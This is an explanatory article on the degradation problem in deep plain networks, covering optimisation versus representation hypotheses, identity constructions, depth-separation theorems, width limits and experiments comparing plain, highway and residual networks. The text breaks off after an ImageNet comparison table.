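# Why deeper neural networks can reach worse training losses than shallower ones

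## Depth, capacity and training loss

A neural network is a function made of layers. Simply stacking more layers onto an already deep network often makes it fit its training data worse, even though a deeper network should be able to fit the data at least as closely as a shallower one, since adding layers usually enlarges the range of functions a network can compute. Adding shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it largely removes the problem.

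A deeper network can reach a worse training loss than a shallower one either because no setting of its weights gives a low loss, or because such a setting exists but training does not find it.

### Layers and nonlinearities

A layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) and returns another. It multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to each entry separately. With $z^0 = x$ for the network's input, layer $l$ computes

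$$h^l = W^l z^{l-1} + b^l, \qquad z^l = \phi(h^l).$$

The last layer, $L$, usually has no activation, so the network's output is $h^L$. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of entries in the largest vector between input and output. Training adjusts the entries of the matrices and bias vectors, together called the weights, but doesn't change the arrangement of layers, called the architecture.

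Two activations come up again and again. ReLU, or $\max(0, t)$, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The other is

$$\tanh(t) = \frac{e^t - e^{-t}}{e^t + e^{-t}},$$

which squeezes every number into the interval from −1 to 1 and is almost flat for large inputs.

Without an activation, depth adds nothing to what a network can compute. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works through the case of two layers. If the first has matrix $A$ and bias vector $a$, and the second has $B$ and $c$, the output is

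$$B(Ax + a) + c = BA\,x + (Ba + c).$$

The right-hand side has one matrix and one bias vector, so the two layers compute the same function as a single layer. Repeating this step reduces a stack of fifty layers to one.

A network with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region if it is wide enough and its activation is continuous and not a polynomial. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, points out that deeper networks can often do this with far fewer weights. But capacity, the set of functions an architecture can compute, doesn't determine whether training will find the right weights. Zhao therefore separates three requirements: the set must contain a good function, training must find it, and it must work on new data.

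### Splitting the test loss

A loss function $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer, for instance by squaring the difference. The training loss is its average over the $n$ training examples,

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The test loss is the same average over examples that played no part in training. In classification, researchers also report the training error and the test error, meaning the share of examples that the network puts in the wrong class. Loss and error usually move together but not always. A two-class network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every training example has a training error of zero and a logarithmic loss of about 0.51. Most theorems about depth concern the loss, and many experiments report the error.

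The test loss splits into three parts:

$$\text{test loss} = \text{optimal loss} + \text{optimisation gap} + \text{generalisation gap}.$$

The optimal loss is the lowest training loss that any setting of the architecture's weights can attain or approach. The definition includes "approach" because some losses, such as the logarithmic loss, may approach zero as the weights grow but never reach it. The optimisation gap is the training loss that a run reaches minus the optimal loss. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss reached. These three quantities sum to the test loss by definition, so the split holds for any network and needs no assumptions.

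Other papers use similar splits but measure the optimisation term differently. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added this term to an older two-part split and measured it by its effect on the expected loss on new data. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, measure it on the training data, as the optimisation gap does here, which suits a question about training loss.

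Take some invented numbers. A 20-layer network has an optimal loss of 0.02, trains to 0.10 and has a test loss of 0.25. A 50-layer network trains to 0.18 and has a test loss of 0.30. The training log of the deeper network contains the 0.18 but not the optimal loss, so at least two accounts of it fit the same log:

| Network | Optimal loss | Optimisation gap | Generalisation gap | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
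| 20 layers | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 50 layers, if good weights exist | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 50 layers, if none exist | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Overfitting cannot produce this pattern. An overfitted network matches its training examples closely, including their accidental features, but does badly on new ones, so it has a low training loss and a wide generalisation gap. In the table, the generalisation gap shrinks with depth, and the worse results are in the first two columns. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a 56-layer network fitted its training images worse than a 20-layer one. They used the name "degradation" for a rise in training error when layers are added to an already deep network.

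Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduce overfitting but can also raise the training loss. A fair comparison of networks of different depths has to hold both fixed.

### How training moves the weights

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly steps in the direction in which the training loss falls fastest:

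$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla F(\theta_t).$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice nearly everyone uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

Gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero, but such a point can be far from the best one. Jiao and colleagues note that convergence to a stationary point does not by itself control the optimisation gap. Gradient descent can also be slow. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, Bottou and Bousquet give a number of steps proportional to the condition number, here the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. The learning rate has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress slow along the shallowest one. Second-order optimisers address this by rescaling the gradient with an estimate of the curvature. The loss of a deep network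 is not convex, so the proportional rule is only a local guide, but a large condition number still slows gradient descent.

Backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradient. Sun (2019), in *Optimization for deep learning*, describes it as two passes. The forward pass computes the layers in order and stores each $z^l$. The backward pass starts from $e$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, and multiplies it by one layer's Jacobian after another. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, here of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. For layer $l$ it is $J_l = D^l W^l$, where the diagonal matrix $D^l$ holds the slopes of the activation at $h^l$; for the last layer, which has no activation, $J_L = W^L$. For one training example, the gradient for the weights of an earlier layer is then

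$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W^l} = D^l \,\big(J_L\, J_{L-1} \cdots J_{l+1}\big)^{\top} e\, \big(z^{l-1}\big)^{\top}.$$

Depth determines the number of factors in the middle product. For the first layer of a 50-layer network, there are 49. If each factor shrinks the vector passing through it by a tenth, less than 0.6 per cent of the vector's length is left at the end (a vanishing gradient), while if each stretches it by a tenth, the vector grows about 107-fold (an exploding gradient).

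Sun has a stripped-down example, with one weight per layer, no activation and the loss

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_L - 1)^2.$$

The optimal loss is zero at every depth, since setting all the weights to 1 attains it. If a 20-layer version starts with every weight at ½, the loss is about 0.5 and the gradient for each weight is about two millionths, so gradient descent barely changes the weights. This network has the capacity to reach zero loss, so its entire loss is optimisation gap.

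The problem can be harder to detect when the derivatives are matrices instead of single numbers. A product of Jacobians may stretch some directions and shrink others, so that the gradient has an ordinary norm even though the product's condition number (its largest singular value divided by its smallest) is very large.

Two standard precautions control the size of signals. The first is initialisation, the choice of weights from which training starts. Consider a unit that adds up $m$ inputs, each multiplied by an independent random weight with mean zero and variance $v$. The mean square of the sum is $mv$ times the mean square of the inputs, so $v = 1/m$ preserves the signal's size. ReLU zeroes the negative half of a symmetric signal, which halves its mean square, so ReLU networks usually use $v = 2/m$. Without the factor of two, the mean square would fall by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about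 $10^{15}$, after fifty layers. For the backward pass, the same reasoning replaces the number of inputs with the number of outputs. Xavier initialisation, a common scheme, compromises between the two.

Normalisation, the second precaution, acts at every training step, whereas initialisation acts only once. Batch normalisation subtracts the current batch's mean from each unit's value before the activation, divides by the batch's standard deviation, and then applies a trainable scale and shift. Layer normalisation rescales across the units of a layer within a single example. Both rescalings are part of the network, so backpropagation differentiates through them. Sun contrasts this with rescaling the values after each update, which may ruin the convergence of gradient descent. Normalisation keeps the size of a layer's output steady, but that alone does not fix the condition number of a long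 product of Jacobians.

### Plain and residual blocks

A block is a short run of layers, often two. Write $F(x)$ for what those layers compute from the block's input $x$, for example $F(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x)$ with the biases left out. (This $F$ is a different object from the training loss.) A plain block returns $F(x)$. A residual block adds its input back in:

| | Plain block | Residual block |
|---|---|---|
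| Output | $F(x)$ | $x + F(x)$ |
| Jacobian | $J_F$ | $I + J_F$ |
| Output when all weights are zero | $0$ | $x$ |

The path that carries $x$ around the layers is called a shortcut, skip connection or residual connection. A plain network has no shortcuts, so each layer receives only the previous layer's output. A residual network consists of blocks with shortcuts. ResNet is the family of residual networks for image recognition that He and colleagues introduced in 2015. ResNet blocks apply another ReLU after the addition, though theoretical papers often omit it. When a block's input and output have the same width, the shortcut adds no weights, so a plain network and its residual counterpart can have the same depth, width and number of weights.

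The gradient of a residual network is still a product, but of different factors. Two blocks in a row give

$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term carries the gradient back without multiplying it by any weights.

The last row of the table also matters because a residual block becomes an identity mapping, a function that returns its input unchanged, when its weights go to zero. A plain ReLU block can also act as the identity, at least on inputs with no negative entries, but it needs particular weights, such as ones on the diagonal of each matrix and zeros everywhere else. Random initialisation starts the block far from such weights.

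### Two hypotheses

The standard argument that added depth should not worsen training loss relies on the identity mapping. If we copy a trained shallow network's layers into a deeper network and set the added layers to the identity, the deeper network computes the same function and has the same training loss. Its optimal loss can therefore be no higher than the shallow network's loss. He and colleagues concluded that their training methods could not find a solution as good as this one, or could not do so in feasible time. *Residual Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, says more bluntly that degradation is a failure of optimisation, not capacity.

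That is one of two hypotheses. Under the optimisation hypothesis, the deeper plain network's optimal loss is no higher than the loss the shallower network reached, but training does not reach that optimum. Under the representation hypothesis, the deeper network's optimal loss is higher than the shallower network's loss, perhaps because the added layers cannot pass their input through intact, and no training method could close the gap. In the invented example, the threshold is the 20-layer network's loss of 0.10. The second row of the table illustrates the optimisation hypothesis, and the third illustrates the representation hypothesis.

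The representation hypothesis is easier to refute than to establish. A single setting of the deeper network's weights with a training loss of 0.10 or less would refute it for that network, whether someone builds that setting by hand or reaches it from another initialisation or with another optimiser. Establishing the hypothesis requires a proof that no weights get below some floor above 0.10. Without such a proof, many long runs with different starting points and optimisers that all settled at the same loss above 0.10 would support it only weakly, since the runs could share the same training difficulty.

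Shortcuts add $x$ to a block's output, which changes both the gradients and the functions a block of a given size can compute. If a residual network trains well where its plain counterpart does not, the result is therefore compatible with both hypotheses. Widening the layers is also an ambiguous test, because extra width can both lower the optimal loss and make training easier.

The optimisation hypothesis also covers two different failures. Training may stop at a poor stationary point, or it may be approaching a low loss too slowly to reach it in a practical amount of time. Longer training can distinguish these in principle, but a very slow descent and a true standstill look similar on a loss curve. The explanation can also differ between networks, and in a narrow enough plain network both the optimal loss and the optimisation gap could rise with depth.

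## What theorems say about the loss that extra layers can reach

Copying a shallow network into a deeper one and setting the added layers to the identity leaves the training loss unchanged. For a shallow network with weights $\theta$ and training loss $F_{\text{shallow}}(\theta)$, this nesting argument gives

$$\inf_{\theta'} F_{\text{deep}}(\theta') \;\le\; F_{\text{shallow}}(\theta).$$

The argument holds for any data, loss function or training method, provided that a layer with a nonlinear activation can act as the identity.

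### Building the identity from nonlinear layers

A ReLU layer with $W = I$ and $b = 0$ is an exact identity if it comes after another ReLU layer, since its inputs are then never negative.

If some inputs are negative, two units per entry are enough, because

$$x = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

A ReLU layer can preserve its input because $x = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$. For $x = -3$, the right-hand side is $0 - 3$. The next layer's weights perform the subtraction, but computing both terms doubles the width. On a finite training set, the layer can avoid the extra width by computing $\text{ReLU}(x + c) = x + c$, where $c$ is larger than the absolute value of any entry that occurs. The next layer's bias then subtracts $c$, which recovers $x$ exactly on every training example.

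A tanh layer can only approximate the identity. Near zero, $\tanh(u) \approx u - u^3/3$, so a network can multiply the signal by a small factor $\varepsilon$ before the tanh and by $1/\varepsilon$ in the next ordinary layer. For inputs between −1 and 1, a stack of $k$ such layers has an error of at most about $k\varepsilon^2/3$, which is 0.0012 for 36 layers and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The error tends to zero with $\varepsilon$. Since the optimal loss is the lowest value that networks can get arbitrarily close to, the inequality above still holds.

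The added layers must be wide enough to carry the signal, and they must not downsample, meaning reduce the image's resolution. The image-recognition networks of He and colleagues satisfy both conditions. Their plain networks for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, have one convolutional layer, then three stages of $2n$ convolutional layers each, with 16, 32 and 64 channels, and then one classification layer. Setting $n = 3$ gives 20 layers and $n = 9$ gives 56, so the deeper network has 12 extra layers in each stage. Both networks downsample at the same two points.

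A convolutional layer computes each output value from a small neighbourhood of the input, here 3 by 3 pixels across all channels. It becomes the identity when the weight from each channel's central pixel to the same channel of the output is 1 and all other weights are 0.

### The price of identity layers under weight decay

The remaining condition is that training puts no price on the identity weights. With weight decay $\lambda$, training minimises

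$$F(\theta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

and an identity layer adds to the second term. He and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.0001$. An identity kernel contains a single 1 per channel, so its squared norm equals the number of channels.

| Channels | Added layers | Total squared norm | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 192 | 0.010 |
| 32 | 12 | 384 | 0.019 |
| 64 | 12 | 768 | 0.038 |
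| All stages | 36 | 1,344 | 0.067 |

A penalty of 0.067 is not negligible, since it equals the logarithmic loss of a classifier that gives the correct class a probability of about 0.935 on every image. If the shallow network already fits its data closely, training could lower the penalised total by moving some of the identity layers away from the identity, even though this worsens the fit.

Batch normalisation removes this penalty. Multiplying all the weights of an identity kernel by a positive number $a$ also multiplies the layer's values, their mean and their standard deviation by $a$, and normalisation cancels this factor. The weights can therefore shrink without changing the function, and at $a = 0.1$ the penalty is a hundred times smaller. The only limit is the tiny constant that implementations add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.

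Normalisation must also leave the signal unchanged, which it does if the trainable scale and shift restore the channel's original standard deviation and mean. (If weight decay also applies to the scale and shift, they can shrink in the same way, because the next layer's normalisation cancels any factor common to both.) During training the restoration is slightly inexact, because the batch statistics fluctuate while the scale and shift stay fixed. It is exact in evaluation, where fixed averages normally replace the batch statistics.

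So some setting of the 56-layer network's weights is at least as good as the trained 20-layer network, and weight decay doesn't rule it out. The representation hypothesis therefore fails for this pair of networks, and the higher training error that He and colleagues measured at 56 layers has to come from optimisation.

*On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) builds on Jacot's earlier work on very deep plain networks. It measures each function by the smallest squared weight norm with which an architecture can represent it. In a very deep plain network without normalisation, the representation with the smallest norm uses the first few layers to compress the input to $k$ dimensions and the last few to compute the output from them. Nearly all the layers in between act as the identity on those $k$ dimensions. These middle layers account for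 most of the squared norm, so weight decay pushes the network towards functions with a small $k$.

In a plain linear network, which has no activation, the squared norm of the weights needed to fit a target can grow with depth. If the target is a matrix of rank $r$ whose nonzero singular values all equal 1, a network of $L$ layers needs a total squared norm of at least $rL$, or 500 for rank 10 and 50 layers. In a residual network, however, the blocks can have zero weights. For two-layer blocks in the limit of infinite depth, Boix-Adsera shows that a singular value $\sigma$ above $\lambda$ adds $\lambda(1 + \log(\sigma/\lambda))$ to the weight penalty, where $\lambda$ here is the strength of the penalty on weights in the blocks relative to those in the input and output layers. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a singular value of 1 adds 0.33 in this limit. His formula for finite depth gives about 0.53 for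 one block and 0.36 for ten, so the penalty falls slightly with depth.

Shortcuts don't remove the bias toward low rank altogether. When $\lambda$ is very small, the minimum weight penalty for a residual network is roughly proportional to the rank, because the input and output layers still need weights for each dimension. Boix-Adsera also warns that training may not find the weights with the smallest penalty, so the result doesn't guarantee that a trained network will have low rank.

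### What depth can gain

The nesting argument only shows that depth does no harm to the optimal loss. Depth-separation theorems show that it can lower the loss a great deal. The simplest example comes from Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*. It starts from the tent map, which three ReLU units compute in two layers:

$$f(z) = \text{ReLU}\big(2\,\text{ReLU}(z) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(z - \tfrac12)\big).$$

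On the interval from 0 to 1, this function rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at $z = ½$ and falls back to 0. Now apply it repeatedly. The left half of the interval stretches over the whole interval, and so does the right half, in reverse. Every further application therefore traces the previous graph twice:

| Applications $k$ | Peaks at | Straight pieces | ReLU units | Value at $z = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
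| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1/4, 3/4 | 4 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 | 8 | 9 | 0.4 |

After $k$ applications, $3k$ units produce $2^k$ pieces. A network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units has at most $m + 1$ pieces on a line, because each unit adds at most one bend. Twenty applications take 60 units in 40 layers, and a network with one hidden layer would need more than a million units to match them exactly.

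Telgarsky used this count to prove that for every $k$ there is a network with $2k^3 + 8$ layers and $3k^3 + 12$ units that no ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units can approximate to within an average distance of 1/64. The proof uses the fact that adding units increases the number of oscillations only polynomially, while composing layers multiplies it.

A version of the theorem applies directly to training error. At the nine multiples of 1/8 from 0 to 1, the three-fold tent has heights 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If these heights are the labels, a classifier that switches its answer only once along the line gets at least four of the nine wrong. More generally, Telgarsky constructs $2^k + 1$ labelled points on which any network with at most $2^{k-2}$ intervals of constant prediction has an error of at least a quarter. On such a training set, even the best weights for the shallow network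 leave a high training error, whichever optimiser is used.

Telgarsky also proved that such labellings are rare. If the labels are random and the number of points is large compared with the number of weights times the square of the depth (up to a logarithmic factor), then with high probability the deep network misclassifies at least a quarter of the points, whatever its weights.

A single extra layer can also matter. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) constructs a function of $d$ inputs that a small 3-layer network can express, but that a 2-layer network cannot approximate beyond a certain accuracy unless its width is exponential in $d$. The function is approximately radial, meaning that it depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. For a decade nobody could prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower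 network had three layers or more.

Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, closed that gap for every pair of neighbouring depths. For each $k \ge 2$ there is a function that a network with $k+1$ layers computes at a width of order $d^4$, while a $k$-layer network needs a width of roughly $2^d/(2d(k-1))$ to bring its mean squared error below 1/24. However, all of the data lies at a distance from the origin that grows exponentially with $d$, and rescaling the inputs to a normal range makes the function exponentially steep. Safran also cites a contrasting result by Hsu and colleagues that 2-layer networks of polynomial width can reach any fixed accuracy when the inputs are uniform on a cube and the target's steepness stays bounded.

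Depth can also help on more ordinary functions, though by less. According to a summary in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017), Safran and Shamir showed that networks can approximate sufficiently nonlinear smooth functions to error $\epsilon$ with a number of layers and weights that is only polynomial in $\log(1/\epsilon)$. If the depth is fixed, the number of weights must grow at least as fast as $1/\epsilon$.

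### Whether training finds these functions

All these theorems concern the optimal loss. In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) asked whether gradient descent can reach it, using data with a fractal structure. Their main case is the Cantor set, built by removing the middle third of an interval and then repeating this on each remaining piece, for $n$ rounds in total. Positive examples lie in the pieces that remain and negative examples in the gaps. A network of width 10 and depth $2n + 1$ can classify them perfectly, because each block folds the two halves of the set on top of each other, much like the tent map.

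The difficulty depends on where the negative examples are. In the "fine" version, they all lie in the gaps from the last round. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that, with high probability, a randomly initialised network has an error of one half and a gradient of exactly zero on the full distribution when $n$ is large enough. The remaining pieces have a total length of $(2/3)^n$, which soon becomes so small that the network probably has no bends inside any piece from the previous round. The network is then linear on each of those pieces, where positive and negative examples balance, so no small change in the weights helps. Full-batch gradient descent therefore stops at the first step. For stochastic gradient descent, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the loss surface is too flat almost everywhere for noise to lead it to a good solution.

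For a network with 100 layers of width 10 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, 39 rounds are enough under the bound. A perfect classifier exists at depth 79, so the 100-layer network can represent one, but its training starts with no gradient. With 39 rounds, however, the last gaps are about $10^{-19}$ wide, too narrow for ordinary computer arithmetic to resolve near 1. The theorem also assumes much smaller initial weights than the usual schemes give.

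Deeper networks did outperform shallow ones on test data when the negative examples were spread evenly over all the rounds, and a wide enough 5-layer network reached almost zero error. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz found this by training networks on a two-dimensional Cantor set with five rounds, using 50,000 examples and a million steps of Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent. Accuracy fell sharply as they moved the negative examples towards the finer gaps. They conjecture that gradient training of a deep network fails whenever shallow networks can do no better than chance.

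In these hard cases the deep network has a large optimisation gap, but the shallow network does badly too, so they aren't examples of degradation, in which the shallower network reaches the lower training loss. The theorem does establish that a low optimal loss is a poor guide to the loss that training reaches.

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, pieces on which it computes a single linear function. Montúfar and colleagues proved in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) that the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth. But Hanin and Rolnick found in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that, with random initial weights, the expected number of regions along a line is proportional to the number of units, regardless of how they are arranged in layers. This is because each unit's value usually varies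 too gently along the line to cross its threshold more than a few times.

They then trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The number of regions along a line started at about one per unit, dipped early in training, and then recovered, never moving far from that value. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights of a repeated tent map, most of its pieces disappeared. Their follow-up, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), found about $N^2/2$ regions in a two-dimensional slice through a network with $N$ units, and that number also changed little during training. The weight settings behind the depth-separation theorems are therefore fragile, and ordinary training starts and stays far from them.

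### Networks no wider than their input

Some plain networks do have a floor under their loss that no amount of depth removes. Consider a network with one input and one ReLU unit per hidden layer. Each layer computes a function that never changes direction, and a composition of such functions never changes direction either. Give it three training examples, with targets 1, 0 and 1 at the inputs −1, 0 and 1. The best it can do is predict ½, ½ and 1, for a mean squared error of 1/6, at any depth. A single residual block of the same width fits all three exactly, since

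$$x + 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x) = |x|.$$

The floor is a limit on what the network can represent, but it stays at 1/6 however many layers we add. The shifted identity described earlier works when the layers have equal width, so the nesting argument still applies. The optimal loss could rise with depth only if the added layers were narrower than the signal they carry or failed one of the other conditions.

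Several theorems generalise the example. Hanin and Sellke (2017) showed that ReLU networks of width $d$ cannot approximate every continuous function of $d$ inputs, whatever their depth, and that width $d + 1$ is enough. Lu and colleagues (2017) proved a related limit for average error over the whole input space, and Johnson (2018) extended the width limit to other activations. The limit does not apply to residual networks. Lin and Jegelka (2018) proved that a deep enough stack of residual blocks, each with a single hidden ReLU unit, can approximate any integrable function of $d$ inputs in average absolute error. The shortcut carries all $d$ numbers forward, and each block makes one small change to them.

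Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, found a geometric reason for the limit. Suppose two classes form interlocked rings in three-dimensional space. To classify them perfectly, a network has to unlink the rings and move them to opposite sides of a plane. Ren and Lim proved that a plain network of width 3 with a monotonic activation, such as ReLU, cannot do this at any depth. An invertible matrix stretches or rotates space but leaves the rings linked. ReLU can squash the rings together, but they stay linked as long as they don't touch. A matrix that flattens space to a plane forces the rings to intersect, and no later layer can separate points that have merged. A residual block can unlink the rings by folding space with $|x|$.

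They tested this on 6,000 points scattered around two such rings, with 80 per cent for training. They trained width-3 networks at 12 depths from 3 to 20 layers, with 30 random seeds per depth, using either ReLU or GELU, a smooth activation that dips slightly below zero before it rises. The accuracies below are for held-out points, in per cent:

| Layers | ReLU, mean | ReLU, best | GELU, mean | GELU, best |
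|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.3 | 92.8 | 89.3 | 92.9 |
| 5 | 77.1 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 63.1 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 100.0 |
| 12 | 57.7 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 53.5 | 91.4 | 72.8 | 92.6 |
| 20 | 50.3 | 54.4 | 52.8 | 90.1 |

No ReLU run got above 92.8 per cent. In a separate comparison at depths from 3 to 8, residual ReLU networks of the same width averaged between 96.6 and 98.5 per cent, and at every depth the best run reached 100 per cent.

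The ceiling in the table's "ReLU, best" column fits the theorem. The fall in the mean from 84.3 to 50.3 per cent must have a different cause, because a 20-layer network could copy the best 3-layer one and add 17 identity layers. Ren and Lim attribute this fall to optimisation.

The theorem rules out perfect classification of the complete rings, but it doesn't imply the observed accuracy ceiling. A network might make all its mistakes in a small patch with few or no training points, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the loss on a finite sample stays above any particular level. The figures are also held-out accuracies, which measure training loss only indirectly.

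The width limit is unlikely to matter for the networks in which He and colleagues found degradation. Ren and Lim count the width of a convolutional layer as channels times height times width. A CIFAR-10 image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers, so the threshold of $d + 1$ is 3,073. The layers in the three stages of the CIFAR-10 networks have widths of 16,384, 8,192 and 4,096, all above that threshold.

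### Shortcuts and linear regions

Shortcuts may also make wider networks more expressive. Joyce and Verschelde (2025) argue in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* that they do, and that shortcuts therefore do more than make optimisation easier. They wrote an algorithm that finds every linear region of a small ReLU network and applied it to randomly initialised networks, 50 with shortcuts and 50 without for each architecture. The networks with shortcuts had more regions in all six comparisons, and the differences were statistically significant.

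The table sets three of the comparisons beside Hanin and Rolnick's $N^2/2$ and the number of regions that Montúfar and colleagues prove a plain network can have for some setting of its weights. Both figures assume two inputs, as in Joyce and Verschelde's training runs.

| Hidden layers × units | With shortcuts | Without | $N^2/2$ | Attainable without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 6 | 137.6 | 115.7 | 162 | at least 1,782 |
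| 5 × 4 | 96.7 | 53.3 | 200 | at least 2,816 |
| 6 × 5 | 206.8 | 117.7 | 450 | at least 16,384 |

With six layers of five units, the shortcuts add about 90 regions on average, but some plain network of that size has more than 16,000. Joyce and Verschelde note that networks with and without shortcuts share the same upper bound. Their experiment therefore compares typical starting points, not the sets of functions that the two architectures can compute. The larger counts may also be partly due to larger signals, because each shortcut adds a second layer's output to a layer's input under the same initialisation, and the average number of regions depends on how steeply each unit's value changes.

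Shortcuts enlarge the set of functions that narrow networks can compute, as the $|x|$ example proves, but extra width can always make up for their absence. A residual block with a ReLU after the addition computes $\text{ReLU}(x + W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x))$ from a non-negative input $x$. The first layer of a plain network can compute $\text{ReLU}(W_1 x)$ and use additional units to copy $x$. The second layer then adds the two with the weights $W_2$ and $I$. If we ignore normalisation, a plain network of the same depth and at most twice the width can compute everything that a stack of such blocks can, so its optimal loss is no higher than the stack's.

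## Experiments in which deeper plain networks fit their training data worse

Adding layers to a plain network can raise the loss that training reaches, even when those layers are able to copy their input and so cannot raise the optimal loss. Researchers came across this in 2014 while looking for fast image classifiers.

### Extra layers on an ImageNet network

He and Sun (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*, compared networks on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept the amount of computation fixed, so deeper networks had to have narrower layers or smaller filters. Greater depth helped at first, but some of the deepest designs performed the same as shallower ones or worse. To check whether these networks were just too narrow, He and Sun removed the limit on computation, took a network with nine convolutional and three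 fully connected layers, and added convolutional layers of the same width near its end.

| Added layers | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.5 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 34.0 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 6 | 34.0 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 34.2 | 13.6 |

Top-1 error is the share of validation images for which the network's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which all of its first five guesses are wrong. Both fall until four layers have been added and then rise. He and Sun ruled out overfitting because the training errors were "also clearly worse", though they did not report the figures. The effect is small enough that even with eight added layers, the network does better than the one they started from.

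This experiment does not fully rule out the representation hypothesis. The added layers had 2-by-2 filters, and each pair of them shrank the 18-by-18 grid of values to 17 by 17 before restoring it. Such a pair can't copy its input, so the nesting argument does not quite apply. He and Sun did see similar results with 3-by-3 filters, which can copy. But identity layers would also have raised the penalised loss considerably, because weight decay was five times as strong as in the later ResNet experiments and batch normalisation, which cancels this increase, was not yet available. One identity layer with 256 channels would have added 0.064, and eight would have added 0.51.

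### Up to 100 layers on handwritten digits

A few months later, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber tested much greater depths. They were introducing highway networks, in which each layer has a shortcut controlled by a trainable gate. If $H(x)$ is what an ordinary layer would compute, a highway layer returns

$$y = T(x)\,H(x) + \big(1 - T(x)\big)\,x,$$

where the gate $T(x)$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each entry. A negative starting bias keeps the gates nearly closed. At a bias of −3, for example, $T$ is about 0.05, so the layer begins by passing on about 95 per cent of its input.

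Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, trained plain and highway networks with 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on the MNIST digits. Plain layers had 71 units and highway layers had 50, so both had about 5,000 weights per layer. For each kind of network, they used a random search of 100 runs to vary the learning rate, its decay, the momentum and the activation (ReLU or tanh), then compared the networks using the best settings for each depth.

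The plain networks with 10 and 20 layers reached an average training loss below 0.0001, but the loss was much higher with 50 and 100 layers. Highway networks did about as well with 50 and 100 layers as with 10 and 20. At 100 layers, the highway network's loss was less than a hundredth of the plain network's.

The added layers are all 71 units wide, so the nesting argument applies. The 100-layer plain network's optimal loss is therefore also below 0.0001, and nearly all of the loss it reached is optimisation gap.

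The search also makes it less likely that the deeper networks did worse only because their learning rate was chosen for shallower ones. But a random search can still miss a narrow range of workable settings, and its results vary. *Highway Networks* (2015), a shorter first report by the same three researchers, used 40 runs, and its 100-layer highway network ended with about a tenth of the loss of the 10-layer one. The larger search did not reproduce that advantage.

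None of these networks had batch normalisation, so signals or gradients that vanished or exploded after initialisation could explain the failure at 100 layers.

### Plain and residual networks on ImageNet

He and colleagues designed their comparison to deal with that possibility. Every convolution in their networks has batch normalisation after it. They compared plain networks with 18 and 34 layers, then added a shortcut around every pair of 3-by-3 convolutions in each. The shortcuts add no weights, even where the number of channels doubles, because they fill the new channels with zeros.

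All four networks were also trained the same way. They started from random weights with the variance suited to ReLU and were trained by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in batches of 256 images, for up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through the data. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten whenever the error stopped improving. All four used the same weight decay and no dropout.

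| Layers | Plain, top-1 error (%) | Residual, top-1 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

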